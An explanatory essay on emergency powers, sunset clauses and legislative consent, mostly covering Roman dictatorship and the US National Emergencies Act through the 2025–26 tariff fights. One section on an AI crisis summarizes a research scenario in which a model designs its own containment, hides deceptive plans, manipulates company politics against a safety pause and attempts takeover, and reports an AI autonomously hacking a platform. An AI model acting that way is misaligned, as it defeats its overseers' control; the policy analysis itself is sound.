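# Emergency powers, sunset clauses and legislative consent: the record, and what it means for an AI crisis

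## What emergency powers are and how they are limited

An emergency power is a legal power that a government may use only after someone authorized to do so has declared an emergency or found that one exists. It lets officials act faster or go further than ordinary law allows, for example by banning assemblies, censoring the press, searching homes without a warrant, sending soldiers into the streets or collecting taxes before they are due. International IDEA's *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, a guide for constitution drafters, adds that a government may be able to suspend certain rights (usually not all), set aside some checks on the central executive and delay elections.

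Nearly every state has emergency powers. According to Bjørnskov and Voigt's *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, about 90 percent of the world's constitutions contain emergency provisions, and at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. During the COVID-19 pandemic, at least 125 national governments declared one on health grounds. Horváth's *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions* compares forty countries and finds that only the constitutions of Monaco and Bosnia and Herzegovina have no emergency provisions. Both studies leave out powers that rest on ordinary statutes, which matter a great deal in some countries. The United States, for instance, relies on the National Emergencies Act of 1976 rather than on an emergency chapter in its Constitution.

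Many emergency powers are standby powers, which already exist in law but are unused until someone activates them. Advance authority is emergency power that a legislature grants before the crisis it is meant for.

The usual justification for emergency powers is speed. A legislature has to convene, debate and vote, and in a war or an epidemic it may be unable to meet. The Danish constitution lets the king issue provisional laws in an emergency when parliament cannot assemble. Another justification is that nobody can foresee every emergency. Alexander Hamilton, whom Horváth quotes, thought the dangers to nations "infinite" and concluded that no constitution could wisely shackle the power that deals with them. Theorists still dispute whether legal limits bind in a grave emergency, but most states have written limits.

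After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman gave a more political reason for designing emergency powers in calm conditions. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) argues that if protecting civil liberties means the government can do nothing, politicians will sacrifice those liberties and win applause for it, and each new attack will add more permanent restrictions. Ackerman proposed a temporary regime with some measures always off limits, but conceded that emergency measures "have a habit of continuing well beyond their time of necessity."

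### The Roman dictatorship

Later writers on emergency government keep returning to the Roman Republic's dictatorship as a model. Romans chose two consuls each year, and each consul could veto the other. This protected the city against a new king, but it could also produce deadlock. In times of danger, the Senate could propose a dictator, whom a consul then named. Ackerman points out that the consul could not name himself, so he had every reason to resist unless the need was real. The dictator received a task, such as fighting a war, putting down unrest or holding elections. He outranked every other magistrate while he carried it out, though he depended on the Senate for money. The Roman annals list 88 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC.

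Six of the 94 recorded Roman dictators stayed well past six months, van den Berge reports in *Roman Dictatorship*, and the ancient sources mention no controversy over it. The firm six-month limit in the standard account therefore appears to be wrong, as does Ackerman's claim that none of about ninety dictators broke it. Romans expected a dictator to leave when the job was done. Bryn Mawr Classical Review's 2022 review of *Dictator*, Mark Wilson's history of the office, counts 66 cases, and in only one did the dictator try to outstay his mandate. Custom seems to have restrained dictators more than any written rule did.

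The office fell out of use after 202 BC, and the custom did not survive the 120-year break. In 82 BC the general Sulla, who had just won a civil war, had himself made dictator with no fixed term. He remade Rome's institutions in the interest of one faction and then resigned. Julius Caesar took the title four times between 49 and 44 BC, at first for eleven days, later for ten years and finally in perpetuity. Machiavelli blamed the two generals' ambition and their armies' loyalty to them, and thought the office itself had done Rome only good. If he was right, abolishing the dictatorship earlier would not have saved the Republic. Alternatively, a respected emergency office may have given both men a legitimacy they could not have found elsewhere.

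### Five design choices

Modern emergency laws differ mainly in five choices that their drafters make.

1. Who declares the emergency. In Israel the parliament, the Knesset, can do so. Far more often it is one person: by Bjørnskov and Voigt's count, 129 of 159 emergency constitutions gave the head of state this right in 2017 (81 percent), against 22 of 37 in 1950.

2. Who must consent, and by what majority. Legislative consent is a vote of the legislature that an emergency needs in order to begin or continue. The vote may require a supermajority, a set share above one half. Ackerman proposes an escalating threshold, under which each renewal needs a larger majority than the last: a bare majority for the first two or three months, 60 percent for the next two, then 70, then 80. In 2017, 56 percent of emergency constitutions required some second body to approve a declaration.

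3. What happens if nobody acts. Under lapse by default, an emergency ends unless the legislature votes to continue it. Ackerman would let the executive act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, and for two at most if it is not. Under continuation by default, the emergency goes on unless someone acts to end it. That is how the US statute works as far as Congress is concerned, since a president can renew an emergency each year without a vote. A legislature in this position needs either a legislative veto (a power to cancel an executive act without the executive's agreement) or the votes to pass a new law. A fast-track procedure, which forces a vote within a set number of days, at least keeps its leaders from burying the question.

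4. Which powers the declaration unlocks. Some constitutions grant "all powers necessary" and others give a detailed list. Armenia's constitution of 1995 even ruled out a vote of no confidence during an emergency. By 2017 about 15 percent of emergency provisions did the reverse and forbade anyone to dissolve the legislature while the emergency lasted.

5. Who can review the use of the powers. The legislature can investigate during the emergency, while courts often rule late or defer. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944) the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from their homes, and Congress compensated the people detained only in 1988.

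A sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless someone renews it, belongs under the third heading, but its effect depends heavily on the second. Israeli law limits an emergency to one year, but a simple majority can renew it any number of times. When Ackerman wrote in 2004, every required renewal vote had passed, and the country had been under a state of emergency since its creation.

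Drafters can also offset one choice with another, for example by pairing broad powers with a strict rule on consent. To compare constitutions as a whole, Bjørnskov and Voigt built an index that runs from 0 (the tightest limits on the executive) to 1 (no effective limits). Ghana's constitution scored 0.14 at independence in 1957 and 0.51 in 1969, after a new text gave the head of government the power to declare an emergency. Hungary's constitution of 2011 scored 0.71. Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31, so a constitution's emergency clauses are a poor guide to the kind of government that will use them. One explanation Bjørnskov and Voigt consider for the equal averages is that autocrats overstep the limits without political consequences.

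### What an AI crisis could mean

An AI crisis could begin with a system acting outside its developer's control, or with people making widespread use of a system for attacks. Experts give similar lists of possible catastrophes. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) lists cyberattacks, the misuse of AI for biological weapons, and loss of human control.

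*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes how loss of control might happen. In its scenario, a company uses a new model to automate much of its own AI research. The model speeds that research up tenfold and soon designs most of the security measures meant to contain it, which staff cannot fully check. Within days to months the system surpasses the best human scientists, and it eventually attempts a takeover. The paper offers the scenario as an illustration and calls its particular ending quite unlikely, but some elements are no longer hypothetical. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that an AI system had found vulnerabilities and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and that according to the platform's chief executive "all of this happened autonomously."

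A government facing such an event might want three kinds of power.

An AI shutdown order is a government order to slow, suspend or switch off an AI system. Wasil and colleagues propose that the government halt development of a dangerous model within 48 hours of detecting warning signs. Ackerman would allow a week before a legislature has to vote, so on this timetable the executive would issue the first order alone.

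Officials with control of data centers could lock down the buildings where a model runs and where the developer stores its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Timing matters because an order to the developer no longer covers every copy once a thief or a foreign state has copied the weights, or the developer has published them.

The third power is to compel companies to disclose safety test results, plans for new models and the locations of large computing clusters. President Biden's 2023 executive order required such reports for a time. This power fits awkwardly among emergency powers because a government needs the information to tell whether there is an emergency. If officials may demand it only after declaring an emergency, they will have to guess whether one exists. There is a good case for putting at least the basic reporting duties into ordinary law.

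### Agreeing on the powers beforehand

The main reason to settle these powers early, and across party lines, is that people may disagree during a crisis about whether there is one. Anyone can see a flood, but a model that behaves well while it plans a later deception looks like any other well-behaved model. In the scenario described by Wasil and colleagues, the evaluators believe they could not tell the two apart. Wasil and colleagues also expect that scientists may not fully agree about such risks until an emergency is dangerously close.

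The system could also make the dispute worse. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, which is set inside one company, the system is "a strong political operator" that helps its allies argue that they should have power and that nobody should trust the people who want stronger safety measures. Management then refuses the safety team's request for a pause. Extending this to parties and legislators is an extrapolation, but a plausible one, because a faction that profits from a system or relies on its advice could have the system write its arguments. Parties that have already agreed on what counts as an emergency and who acts on it have less to fight over while the system is running. They would also be bargaining before anyone knows who will hold office in the emergency, so each side has a reason to insist on limits it would want its opponents to obey. The idea has some support in the US Congress,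 where a Democrat and a Republican jointly introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" after the Hugging Face attack.

The opposite worry is that whoever holds office will use the power for other ends. The parties that agree on a law may be long out of government when someone invokes it, and their good intentions will not bind their successors. Ackerman, who favors emergency regimes, still warns that officials may exploit them to declare too many emergencies when ordinary law would do, and that a state of emergency is an excellent campaign tool for the majority party. A government could abuse a shutdown order by switching off a model that its critics depend on, or by threatening to close a company unless it changed how its model answers, and then say that the evidence was too secret to publish. If real AI crises are hard to recognize, it would also be hard to show that a government had invented one.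 A manipulative AI system might even encourage a declaration of emergency, rather than oppose one, if the officials it advised stood to gain.

Emergency powers are more consequential when they cover data centers, because officials who seize a dangerous AI system then have it themselves. Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes government AI systems that could be "unwaveringly obedient," have no fear of prosecution, and cover their tracks when anyone tried to hold the people they serve accountable. An emergency that moved the strongest models from several companies to one executive could therefore concentrate power, meaning that one person or small group would gain control that others could no longer check or reverse. Some of the later steps that Wasil and colleagues foresee, such as nationalizing AI development, could last for years, and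 it is hard to say when a government would have to give the systems back.

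## The US National Emergencies Act, 1976 to 2024

In the early 1970s, a special US Senate committee began studying what would happen if the country ended the one national emergency that senators knew was in force. President Truman had declared it in 1950, during the Korean War, against "communist imperialism." The committee then discovered three more. One was Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, as Little recounts on History.com. Richard Nixon had declared the other two, over a postal strike in 1970 and over currency and foreign trade in 1971, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025).

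No law set an end date for these emergencies, and no president had ended them. While they remained in force, a president could use hundreds of standby powers that Congress had written into statutes over the decades. Congress had in effect lost track of the powers it had granted. It discovered this in the years of Watergate and the bombing of Cambodia, when members were unusually willing to investigate presidents' actions.

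The Senate passed a reform bill without objection in 1974, but the House did not take it up. The House passed a second bill in 1975 with 388 votes in favor, and President Ford signed the National Emergencies Act on September 14, 1976.

### What the Act required

The Act ended the four old emergencies and set rules for new ones. It does not define a national emergency, and it created no new powers. Emergency powers come from other statutes.

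Under the National Emergencies Act, a president who declares an emergency can use only the emergency powers named in the declaration or in a later executive order. The president must also keep an index of significant orders and report to Congress on emergency spending every six months. The emergency ends on each anniversary unless, in the ninety days before, the president has published a notice continuing it and sent the notice to Congress. The Act therefore contains a sunset clause, but the president who uses the emergency powers also decides whether to renew the emergency.

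Congress gave itself two checks. Each house was to "meet to consider a vote" on ending an emergency within six months of the declaration, and every six months after that. Congress could also end an emergency at any time by concurrent resolution, which passes both houses but does not go to the president or become law. Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House in 1975 that members were "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips periodically" with emergencies, and that they would take the blame as well as the glory.

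Ending an emergency ends the powers it gave the president, but the Act does not undo what the president has already done with them. A president who moves quickly can therefore do a good deal before Congress votes on ending the emergency.

### *Chadha* and the two-thirds problem

The concurrent resolution was a legislative veto, one of many that Congress wrote into law in the 1970s. In *Testimony* to a House subcommittee, Dayton (2023) describes some that a single chamber could use and others that needed only the leading members of a committee. The version in the National Emergencies Act was among the more demanding because both houses had to agree.

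*INS v. Chadha*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1983, concerned a single-chamber legislative veto. Immigration law let the executive suspend a person's deportation, but either house of Congress could reject the suspension, as the House did in Jagdish Chadha's case. The Court held that Congress is making law when it changes a person's legal rights, and that the Constitution therefore requires both houses to pass the same measure (bicameralism) and present it to the president to sign or veto (presentment). The House's resolution met neither requirement. A concurrent resolution to end an emergency would have satisfied bicameralism but not presentment. The National Emergencies Act was not before the Court, but few people doubted that the reasoning covered it.

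In 1985 Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution to end an emergency, which the president may sign or veto like a bill. The sponsor, Senator Charles Mathias, who had co-chaired the special committee, argued that Congress was losing little in practice. If majorities in both houses wanted to end an emergency and the president disagreed, "we are at the same point of impasse" with either kind of resolution, and Congress could still override a veto or cut off money. This was true by 1985, but only because *Chadha* had already taken away the concurrent resolution's legal force, leaving Congress with much less power to end an emergency than the 1976 law had given it.

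If every member votes, 218 of the 435 representatives and 51 of the 100 senators could have ended an emergency under the original Act. Ending one against the president's will now takes two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators. Absences lower these totals a little, because the rule counts only members who vote. To keep an emergency in force, the president needs the support of either 146 representatives or 34 senators, and a president's own party nearly always has that many seats in at least one house. An emergency can therefore survive even if majorities in both houses oppose it, including a sizable minority of the president's party.

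*Chadha* left Congress free to pass a law under which an emergency lapses by default unless both houses and the president approve its continuation. Dayton notes that within months of the ruling Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, suggested a fast track for confirming executive actions, and that Senator Joe Biden argued in 1984 for more use of sunset clauses. Congress instead made the smallest change that would keep the Act constitutional, and later bills to reverse the default have not become law.

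### The fast-track procedure, day by day

The Act also sets a timetable for these votes. Its drafters copied the timetable from the War Powers Resolution of 1973, where it was meant to stop opponents from keeping a measure in committee or filibustering it in the Senate. All the deadlines are in calendar days.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | A member of either house introduces a joint resolution, and it goes to a committee. |
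| 1 to 15 | The committee reports the resolution. If it fails to, any House member can move to take the resolution away from it, with 20 minutes of debate and a majority vote. In the Senate the committee loses the resolution automatically. |
| By 18 | The full chamber votes, and a simple majority is enough. Senators cannot filibuster. |
| By 33 | A committee of the other chamber reports. |
| By 36 | The other chamber votes. |
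| By about 48 | This step applies only if the two texts differ. Negotiators from both houses have six days to agree on one text, and both houses then have six days to vote on it. Time to appoint the negotiators comes on top. |
| Afterward | The president signs or vetoes. The Act sets no deadline for a vote to override a veto. |

Even if it keeps to the timetable, Congress needs about five weeks to send a resolution to the president, who can use the emergency powers from the first day. That may be tolerable for a sanctions program, but it would be slow for an AI emergency like the one Wasil and colleagues imagine, in which a system outgrows its overseers' control within days to months.

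The procedure has other gaps. A chamber faces no consequence for missing a deadline. A House majority can set aside a motion to discharge the committee. If the two houses trade amendments instead of appointing negotiators, no deadline applies. And because the timetable counts as part of each chamber's own rules, a majority can suspend it, as the House did in 2021 for the COVID-19 emergency.

By February 2025 members had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and Congress had handled every one it took up through arrangements other than the Act's timetable. The House typically wrote a special rule for the vote, and the Senate usually agreed unanimously on a date. The timetable still has an effect. In 2019 the Senate twice took a resolution away from its committee on exactly the fifteenth day, which suggests that leaders scheduled votes because they knew one was coming anyway.

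In October 2005, Representative George Miller introduced what appears to have been the first resolution to end a national emergency. It concerned President George W. Bush's suspension of wage rules for federal contractors after Hurricane Katrina. Bush revoked the declaration fourteen days later, one day before the committee's deadline. This is only one case, and Bush may have had other reasons, but it is the closest example in the record of the procedure working without a vote.

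### Reviews that Congress did not hold

Congress has rarely held the six-month reviews. The Congressional Research Service found two early ones, both in 1980 and both by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Each time, the committee considered the emergency that President Carter had declared over Iran and wrote to him that there was no need to end it. Its chairman, Frank Church, had also led the special committee that drafted the reform, so he had more reason than most to take the duty seriously. The Service found no public record of another review until Miller's resolution in 2005.

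Congress now treats the provision as an opportunity to vote every six months, and the wording ("shall meet to consider a vote") leaves some room for that reading. But the reading is hard to reconcile with Mazzoli's statement to the House in 1975 that the bill "requires" Congress to consider a resolution every six months. In the Senate, the provision may even have come to limit votes. The Congressional Research Service infers from the timing of a 2023 vote that the Senate allows only one fast-track vote on a given emergency in each six-month period, so a second resolution has to wait for the next period.

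The emergency that Carter declared on November 14, 1979, ten days after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran, is still in force. By November 2024 it had run for 45 years, or ninety review periods. The latest renewal notice, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), is a few paragraphs long. The stated reasons are that relations "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out agreements from January 1981. A second Iran emergency, declared in 1995, is renewed separately each year. The emergency that Bush declared three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, has also continued. *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (Zhang, 2026) reported its latest renewal this September.

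Presidents sometimes let the annual renewal deadline pass. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), a running list by a law institute at New York University, shows no renewal for the 2009 swine flu emergency or for a 2020 emergency over critical minerals, so both should have lapsed after a year. But expiry can have little effect, as when an emergency protecting Russian uranium payments ran out in 2013, a year after President Obama had declared a new one covering the same property. The 1995 Iran emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the previous renewal had come early and the next came at the usual time, but presidents have continued to renew it.

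### How many emergencies and how many powers

Counts vary slightly with the date and the treatment of orders whose status is unclear. In October 2019, 34 emergencies were open, according to a Senate report summarized in *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”* (Aftergood, 2019). The Brennan Center lists 91 declarations as of June 24, 2026, and its status notes show at least 47 still in force. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives nearly the same number of open emergencies. Congress passed the Act because four emergencies had stayed open too long, and the Act now governs more than ten times as many.

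The standby powers are harder to count because they are scattered across the statute book. The Brennan Center finished a two-year study of them in December 2018 and has updated its catalog since. POGO's *Fact Sheet*, an undated paper by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts the number at more than 130. Some are minor, such as waiving rules about garbage disposal at sea. Others would let a president restrict travel, control domestic industrial production or close communications facilities. A president can use these in any national emergency that the underlying statute covers, even if the original reason for the declaration is unrelated to them.

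A president can find new uses for an emergency that remains in force. In 2022, more than two years into the COVID-19 emergency, President Biden announced that a 2003 law allowed him to cancel student loans. The Supreme Court struck the plan down in 2023. Congress's procedure for ending the emergency played no part in stopping it.

### The border wall, 2019

On February 15, 2019, President Trump declared a national emergency at the Mexican border to fund a wall from military and other sources. Congress had just refused to pay for the wall, so the declaration was about as clear a test as the Act could have had.

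The House voted to end the emergency on February 26, by 245 to 182. The Senate agreed on March 14, by 59 to 41, with twelve Republicans in favor. Trump vetoed the resolution the next day. On March 26 the House voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of the two thirds required.

Six months later Congress tried again. The Senate voted 54 to 41 and the House 236 to 174, and Trump vetoed that resolution too. This time the Senate held the override vote, which failed 53 to 36 because it needed 60 votes in favor.

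Dayton points out that under the original Act the emergency would have ended on March 14, 2019. This is probably right, but it assumes that senators would have voted the same way if the president had no veto. Rebuking a president is easier when everyone expects a veto, and some of the twelve Republicans might have stayed with Trump if their votes had settled the matter. However, the resolution could have lost eight senators and still passed, so most of the twelve would have had to change sides to defeat it.

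The episode also weakens Mathias's assurance that Congress could fall back on its control of money. Congress had already declined to fund the wall, and Trump declared the emergency to get around that refusal. The emergency lasted almost two years, until an election brought in a new president. Trump renewed it on January 15, 2021, and Biden ended it five days later, on his first day in office.

### COVID-19, 2020 to 2023

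Trump declared the COVID-19 emergency on March 13, 2020, and Biden renewed it three times. Among other things, it let the health secretary waive requirements in federal health programs. Opposition grew as the pandemic eased. The Senate voted to end the emergency by 48 to 47 in March 2022 and by 62 to 36 that November, but the Democratic-controlled House acted on neither resolution.

Republicans won the House in the 2022 elections, and on February 1, 2023 it passed a new resolution by 229 to 197. The Senate followed on March 29, by 68 to 23. Biden signed it on April 10. This was the only time Congress ended a national emergency between 1976 and the end of 2024.

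Biden signed the resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency, whereas Trump had vetoed the 2019 resolution ending the border emergency. The outcomes differed because Biden had less reason to use his veto. His administration opposed the resolution, but it had already announced that it would let the emergency end on May 11, so signing brought the date forward by about a month. Trump would have had to give up the money for a wall he had promised in his election campaign. The House majority does not explain the difference, since it was smaller for the COVID-19 resolution, which about 54 percent of voting representatives supported, than for the border resolution, which 57 percent supported. Had Biden vetoed the resolution, the House would have needed 55 more votes to override him.

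The two cases suggest that since *Chadha* Congress can end an emergency the president no longer much wants, but majorities in both houses have not been enough to end one the president wants to keep. Two cases are not many, but there is little reason to expect otherwise, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

### The defense: most emergencies are sanctions

The count of open emergencies makes the system look worse than it is. Most declarations rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president freeze property and block transactions to deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The president must declare a national emergency to use it, so sanctions on warlords, drug traffickers or a foreign government produce an "emergency" that most Americans never notice. All but seven of the 79 declarations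 on the Brennan Center list up to the end of 2024 involved IEEPA, as did all but three of the 34 emergencies open in October 2019.

There is good evidence that Congress accepts most of this. On July 18, 2023, the House voted on five resolutions to end sanctions emergencies over the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria. None got more than 30 votes, and at least 381 members opposed each. When a Senate committee approved a bill in 2019 to make emergencies lapse by default, it exempted those that rest only on IEEPA, to "preserve the President's flexibility in deploying economic sanctions," as Aftergood reports. The Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most future declarations even under the stricter rule. On this view, skipping the six-month reviews did the public little harm, because members would mostly have voted to continue the emergencies.

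Presidents have also ended sanctions emergencies when the reason for them went away. They ended the emergency over Nicaragua in 1990, the one over South Africa in 1991 and the one over Liberia in 2015, all without a vote in Congress.

This defense seems right about most individual emergencies but is less convincing about the system as a whole. If Congress broadly agrees with a decades-old sanctions program, it could put the program into ordinary law, and the president would not need to extend the Iran emergency into a forty-eighth year. A lopsided vote is also weak evidence of a careful review. In the Iraq case, 394 representatives voted to keep an emergency that began in 2003 to protect an Iraqi development fund. Obama had ended its main provisions in 2014 but left the emergency open.

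The larger difficulty is that IEEPA's wording could support uses beyond those Congress has accepted. For four decades presidents used it mainly for sanctions and export controls, so members of Congress had little reason to worry about how hard it would be to take the power back. In 2025 Trump invoked it to impose tariffs on imports from most of the world.

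## US emergencies of 2025 and 2026: tariffs, courts and attempts at reform

IEEPA, the law behind most US sanctions, also lets a president regulate or prohibit imports during a declared emergency, but it does not mention tariffs. Congress passed it to curb what it saw as abuses under Richard Nixon, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs*, and expected fast-track votes to check later presidents.

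On February 1, 2025, Trump declared emergencies over Canada, Mexico and China, which he blamed for the flow of fentanyl into the United States, and ordered tariffs on their goods. On April 2 he declared another over the trade deficit and announced a 10 percent tariff on most imports, with higher rates for many countries. He declared an emergency over Brazil on July 30, citing among other complaints its prosecution of a former president, Jair Bolsonaro. On August 6 he ordered a tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil. This needed no new declaration because it rested on an emergency over Russia that Biden had declared in 2021.

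The April emergency fits IEEPA awkwardly. The statute requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat," but the emergency's official title refers to "large and persistent" trade deficits, and the United States has run a goods trade deficit every year since the mid-1970s. Trump argued that decades of deficits had weakened American manufacturing until the country could no longer rely on it in a war.

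### How the House stopped the clock

On March 6, 2025, Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, introduced a joint resolution to end the Canada emergency. The committee's fifteen days to report it would have run out on March 21.

On March 11 the House adopted a rule for debating a bill to keep the government open. Roll Call's *House majority rules when a calendar day isn't what it seems* (2025) describes a sentence that Republican leaders had added to the rule, which said that each remaining day of the session "shall not constitute a calendar day" for any resolution to end an emergency declared on February 1. Since no days counted, the 15-day period could not end. The House was changing its own rules, as it did in 2021 when it suspended the timetable for the COVID-19 emergency, so opponents had no obvious legal remedy.

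The House did the same for the April emergency on April 9, through September 30. But both rules applied only to particular declarations, and neither covered Brazil, so on September 15 the House had to deal with a motion to take a Brazil resolution out of committee. It set the motion aside by a margin of two votes. Deseret News (2025) reported that only two Republicans, Thomas Massie and Don Bacon, broke with their party.

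Leaders closed that gap the next day with *H. Res. 707* (2025), which extended the earlier blocks to March 31, 2026 and switched off the Act's termination procedure for the Brazil emergency altogether. Six Republicans initially voted no, enough to defeat the resolution, according to The Washington Times (2025). Three changed their votes after Speaker Mike Johnson promised to end the blocks on January 31 instead.

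That concession gave the block a sunset clause of its own, so leaders needed a new majority in February 2026 to extend it to July 31. They lost the vote when Massie, Bacon and Kevin Kiley joined every Democrat in voting no. Kiley objected that leaders were trying to "smuggle in unrelated provisions" that expanded their own power, according to Roll Call's *House rejects rule that would block floor votes to end tariffs* (2026). The next day the House voted to end the Canada emergency, with six Republicans in favor and one Democrat against.

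Senate leaders made no similar change to their rules, and the Senate voted five times in 2025.

| Date | Chamber | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 11, 2025 | House | Stop the clock for the February emergencies | Adopted, 216–214 |
| April 2 | Senate | End the Canada emergency | Passed, 51–48 |
| April 30 | Senate | End the April (global tariff) emergency | Failed, 49–49 |
| September 15 | House | Set aside the motion on Brazil | Adopted, 200–198 |
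| September 16 | House | Extend the block and add Brazil | Adopted, 213–211 |
| October 28 | Senate | End the Brazil emergency | Passed, 52–48 |
| October 29 | Senate | End the Canada emergency | Passed, 50–46 |
| October 30 | Senate | End the April emergency | Passed, 51–47 |
| February 10, 2026 | House | Extend the block to July 31 | Rejected, 214–217 |
| February 11 | House | End the Canada emergency | Passed, 219–211 |

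The House took 342 days to vote on a resolution that the Act's timetable would have brought to the floor within 18 days. After that vote, both chambers had voted to end the Canada emergency, but on separate resolutions, so neither had gone to the president. The House version went to the Senate Finance Committee on February 12 and had not advanced by June, according to Congress Docket's *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025*.

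It is also unclear whether the February defeat ended the practice permanently. The House amended its September rule again on March 25, 2026, according to the tracking site FastDemocracy.

### Why members did not want to vote

One of the two main reasons Republicans gave for supporting the block was that the Supreme Court was about to rule. Tom McClintock, who called himself a tariff skeptic, thought it "unwise to alter the status quo" before members knew the scope of the decision. Bacon disagreed, telling reporters that Congress should defend its authority and that "if we don't do it, shame on us" (Fortune, 2026).

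The other reason was the veto. One House Republican, quoted in Semafor's *House clears way for tariff votes* (2026), said "I'm no fan of tariffs," but had voted for the block anyway, since Trump would veto any resolution that passed. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that in January 2026 the House failed to override Trump's vetoes of two unrelated bills, although both had originally passed with more than two thirds of the vote. Many Republicans had switched sides once the president objected. Members who opposed him on tariffs could also expect retribution, which Trump was threatening within an hour of the Canada vote.

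Both reasons are understandable for an individual member, but together they leave Congress with little to do, since a president can nearly always threaten a veto and someone will nearly always have sued. Waiting for the courts may also leave a question unanswered, because judges can decide whether a statute permits tariffs but are poorly placed to decide whether the country still needs a state of emergency.

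### *Learning Resources v. Trump*

In April 2025, the educational toy maker Learning Resources and a group of small importers filed separate lawsuits over the tariffs. The Court of International Trade ruled for the small importers on May 28, and a federal appeals court agreed on August 29. Judges let the government keep collecting the tariffs while it appealed.

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The government's case depended on the words "regulate" and "importation," which appear some distance apart in a long list of powers. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in the main opinion that tariffs are taxes, that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, and that Congress normally names duties explicitly when it lets a president set them. In the law's almost fifty years, no earlier president had used it to impose tariffs.

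Three of the six justices (Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett) also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect clear words from Congress before finding that it has handed over a power of great economic and political importance. The other three (Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson) thought the ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the three dissenters, argued that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports. Nixon put a surcharge on imports in 1971, and an appeals court later upheld the surcharge under an older law with the same wording as IEEPA. Kavanaugh reasoned that if IEEPA lets a president ban a country's goods entirely, it would be odd for the law not to allow the milder step of taxing them. This is a serious argument, though a ban, unlike a tariff, does not let a president raise money without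 Congress.

The Court did not say how importers would get back the money they had paid, which came to well over $100 billion. Its ruling also left other tariff laws in place, and Trump turned to one the same day, section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. That section allows a tariff of up to 15 percent, which lapses after 150 days unless Congress passes a law to extend it.

Above all, the Court did not decide whether there had been an emergency. The government argued that judges could not review the president's declaration. Roberts, in a part of the opinion that only Gorsuch and Barrett joined, treated this argument as a reason for caution about the power itself, since it would mean that only a veto-proof majority in Congress could restrain a president who used it. The trade court had come closer to the question in May 2025, when it found that the fentanyl tariffs did not "deal with" drug trafficking,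 as IEEPA requires, because they only put pressure on other governments. The Supreme Court could decide the case without ruling on that point.

A president who declares a doubtful emergency might therefore still win in court if the statute plainly grants the power being used. The emergencies also remained in force after the ruling. On March 24, 2026, a month after losing the case, Trump notified Congress that the April 2025 emergency would continue for another year (Congressional Record, 2026). A House resolution to end it had been in committee since February 17 and was still there in June.

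### Which check was faster

The first ruling against the tariffs came about six weeks after the small importers sued, and the final one about ten months after. Congress had a procedure designed for speed but never completed it. On this evidence the courts were the better check, although importers kept paying the tariffs for almost nine months after their first victory.

The tariff dispute was unusually well suited to litigation. Thousands of companies had paid identifiable sums, the case depended on the meaning of a statute, and refunds could correct a wrong decision. An AI shutdown order would be harder to litigate. If judges left the order in force during appeals, as they did with the tariffs, a developer could be offline for most of a year before winning. Suspending it after six weeks might put a dangerous system back into use before anyone had settled the facts.

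### A vote without legal force

In June 2026 Congress tried a different kind of measure, and both houses passed a concurrent resolution on the war with Iran. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 says Congress can use such resolutions to order a president to withdraw forces. Trump could not veto the resolution, but measures of this kind have had little or no legal force since *Chadha*. The White House said it had no significance.

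The White House was probably right as a matter of law, but the vote still put majorities in both houses on record. It could help members who want to cut off money for the war. A lawyer challenging a later action could also cite it to show that the president was acting against the will of Congress, which judges have sometimes given weight to.

But when a vote changes nothing, members can use it to please voters who oppose a war without taking responsibility for ending it. The count is therefore uncertain evidence of how they would vote if the outcome depended on them. The Canada resolution, by contrast, would have ended the emergency if it had become law, which may be why House leaders worked so hard to keep it off the floor.

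### The repair bills

Several bills would make emergencies lapse by default instead of continuing by default. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, and Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, reintroduced the *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026) in the House on August 20. Cohen also sponsored H.R. 3908, the *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025*. In the Senate, Republican Rand Paul and Democrat Gary Peters introduced the *REPUBLIC Act* (2024), which a committee then rewrote.

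| | ARTICLE ONE Act | REPUBLIC Act, first version | REPUBLIC Act, committee version | H.R. 3908 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses without approval after | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 20 days on which each chamber meets |
| Congress must renew | Every year | Every 90 days | Every year | Every year |
| Longest possible duration | No limit | 5 years | No limit | 5 years |
| Emergencies that use only IEEPA | Exempt | Covered | Exempt | Exempt, along with related sanctions laws |
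| Tariffs under IEEPA | Not addressed | Banned | Banned | Not addressed |

All four versions would require approval by joint resolution, which the president has to sign. A president who wants the emergency would readily sign, so in practice the president would need a simple majority in each house, instead of just over a third of one house as now.

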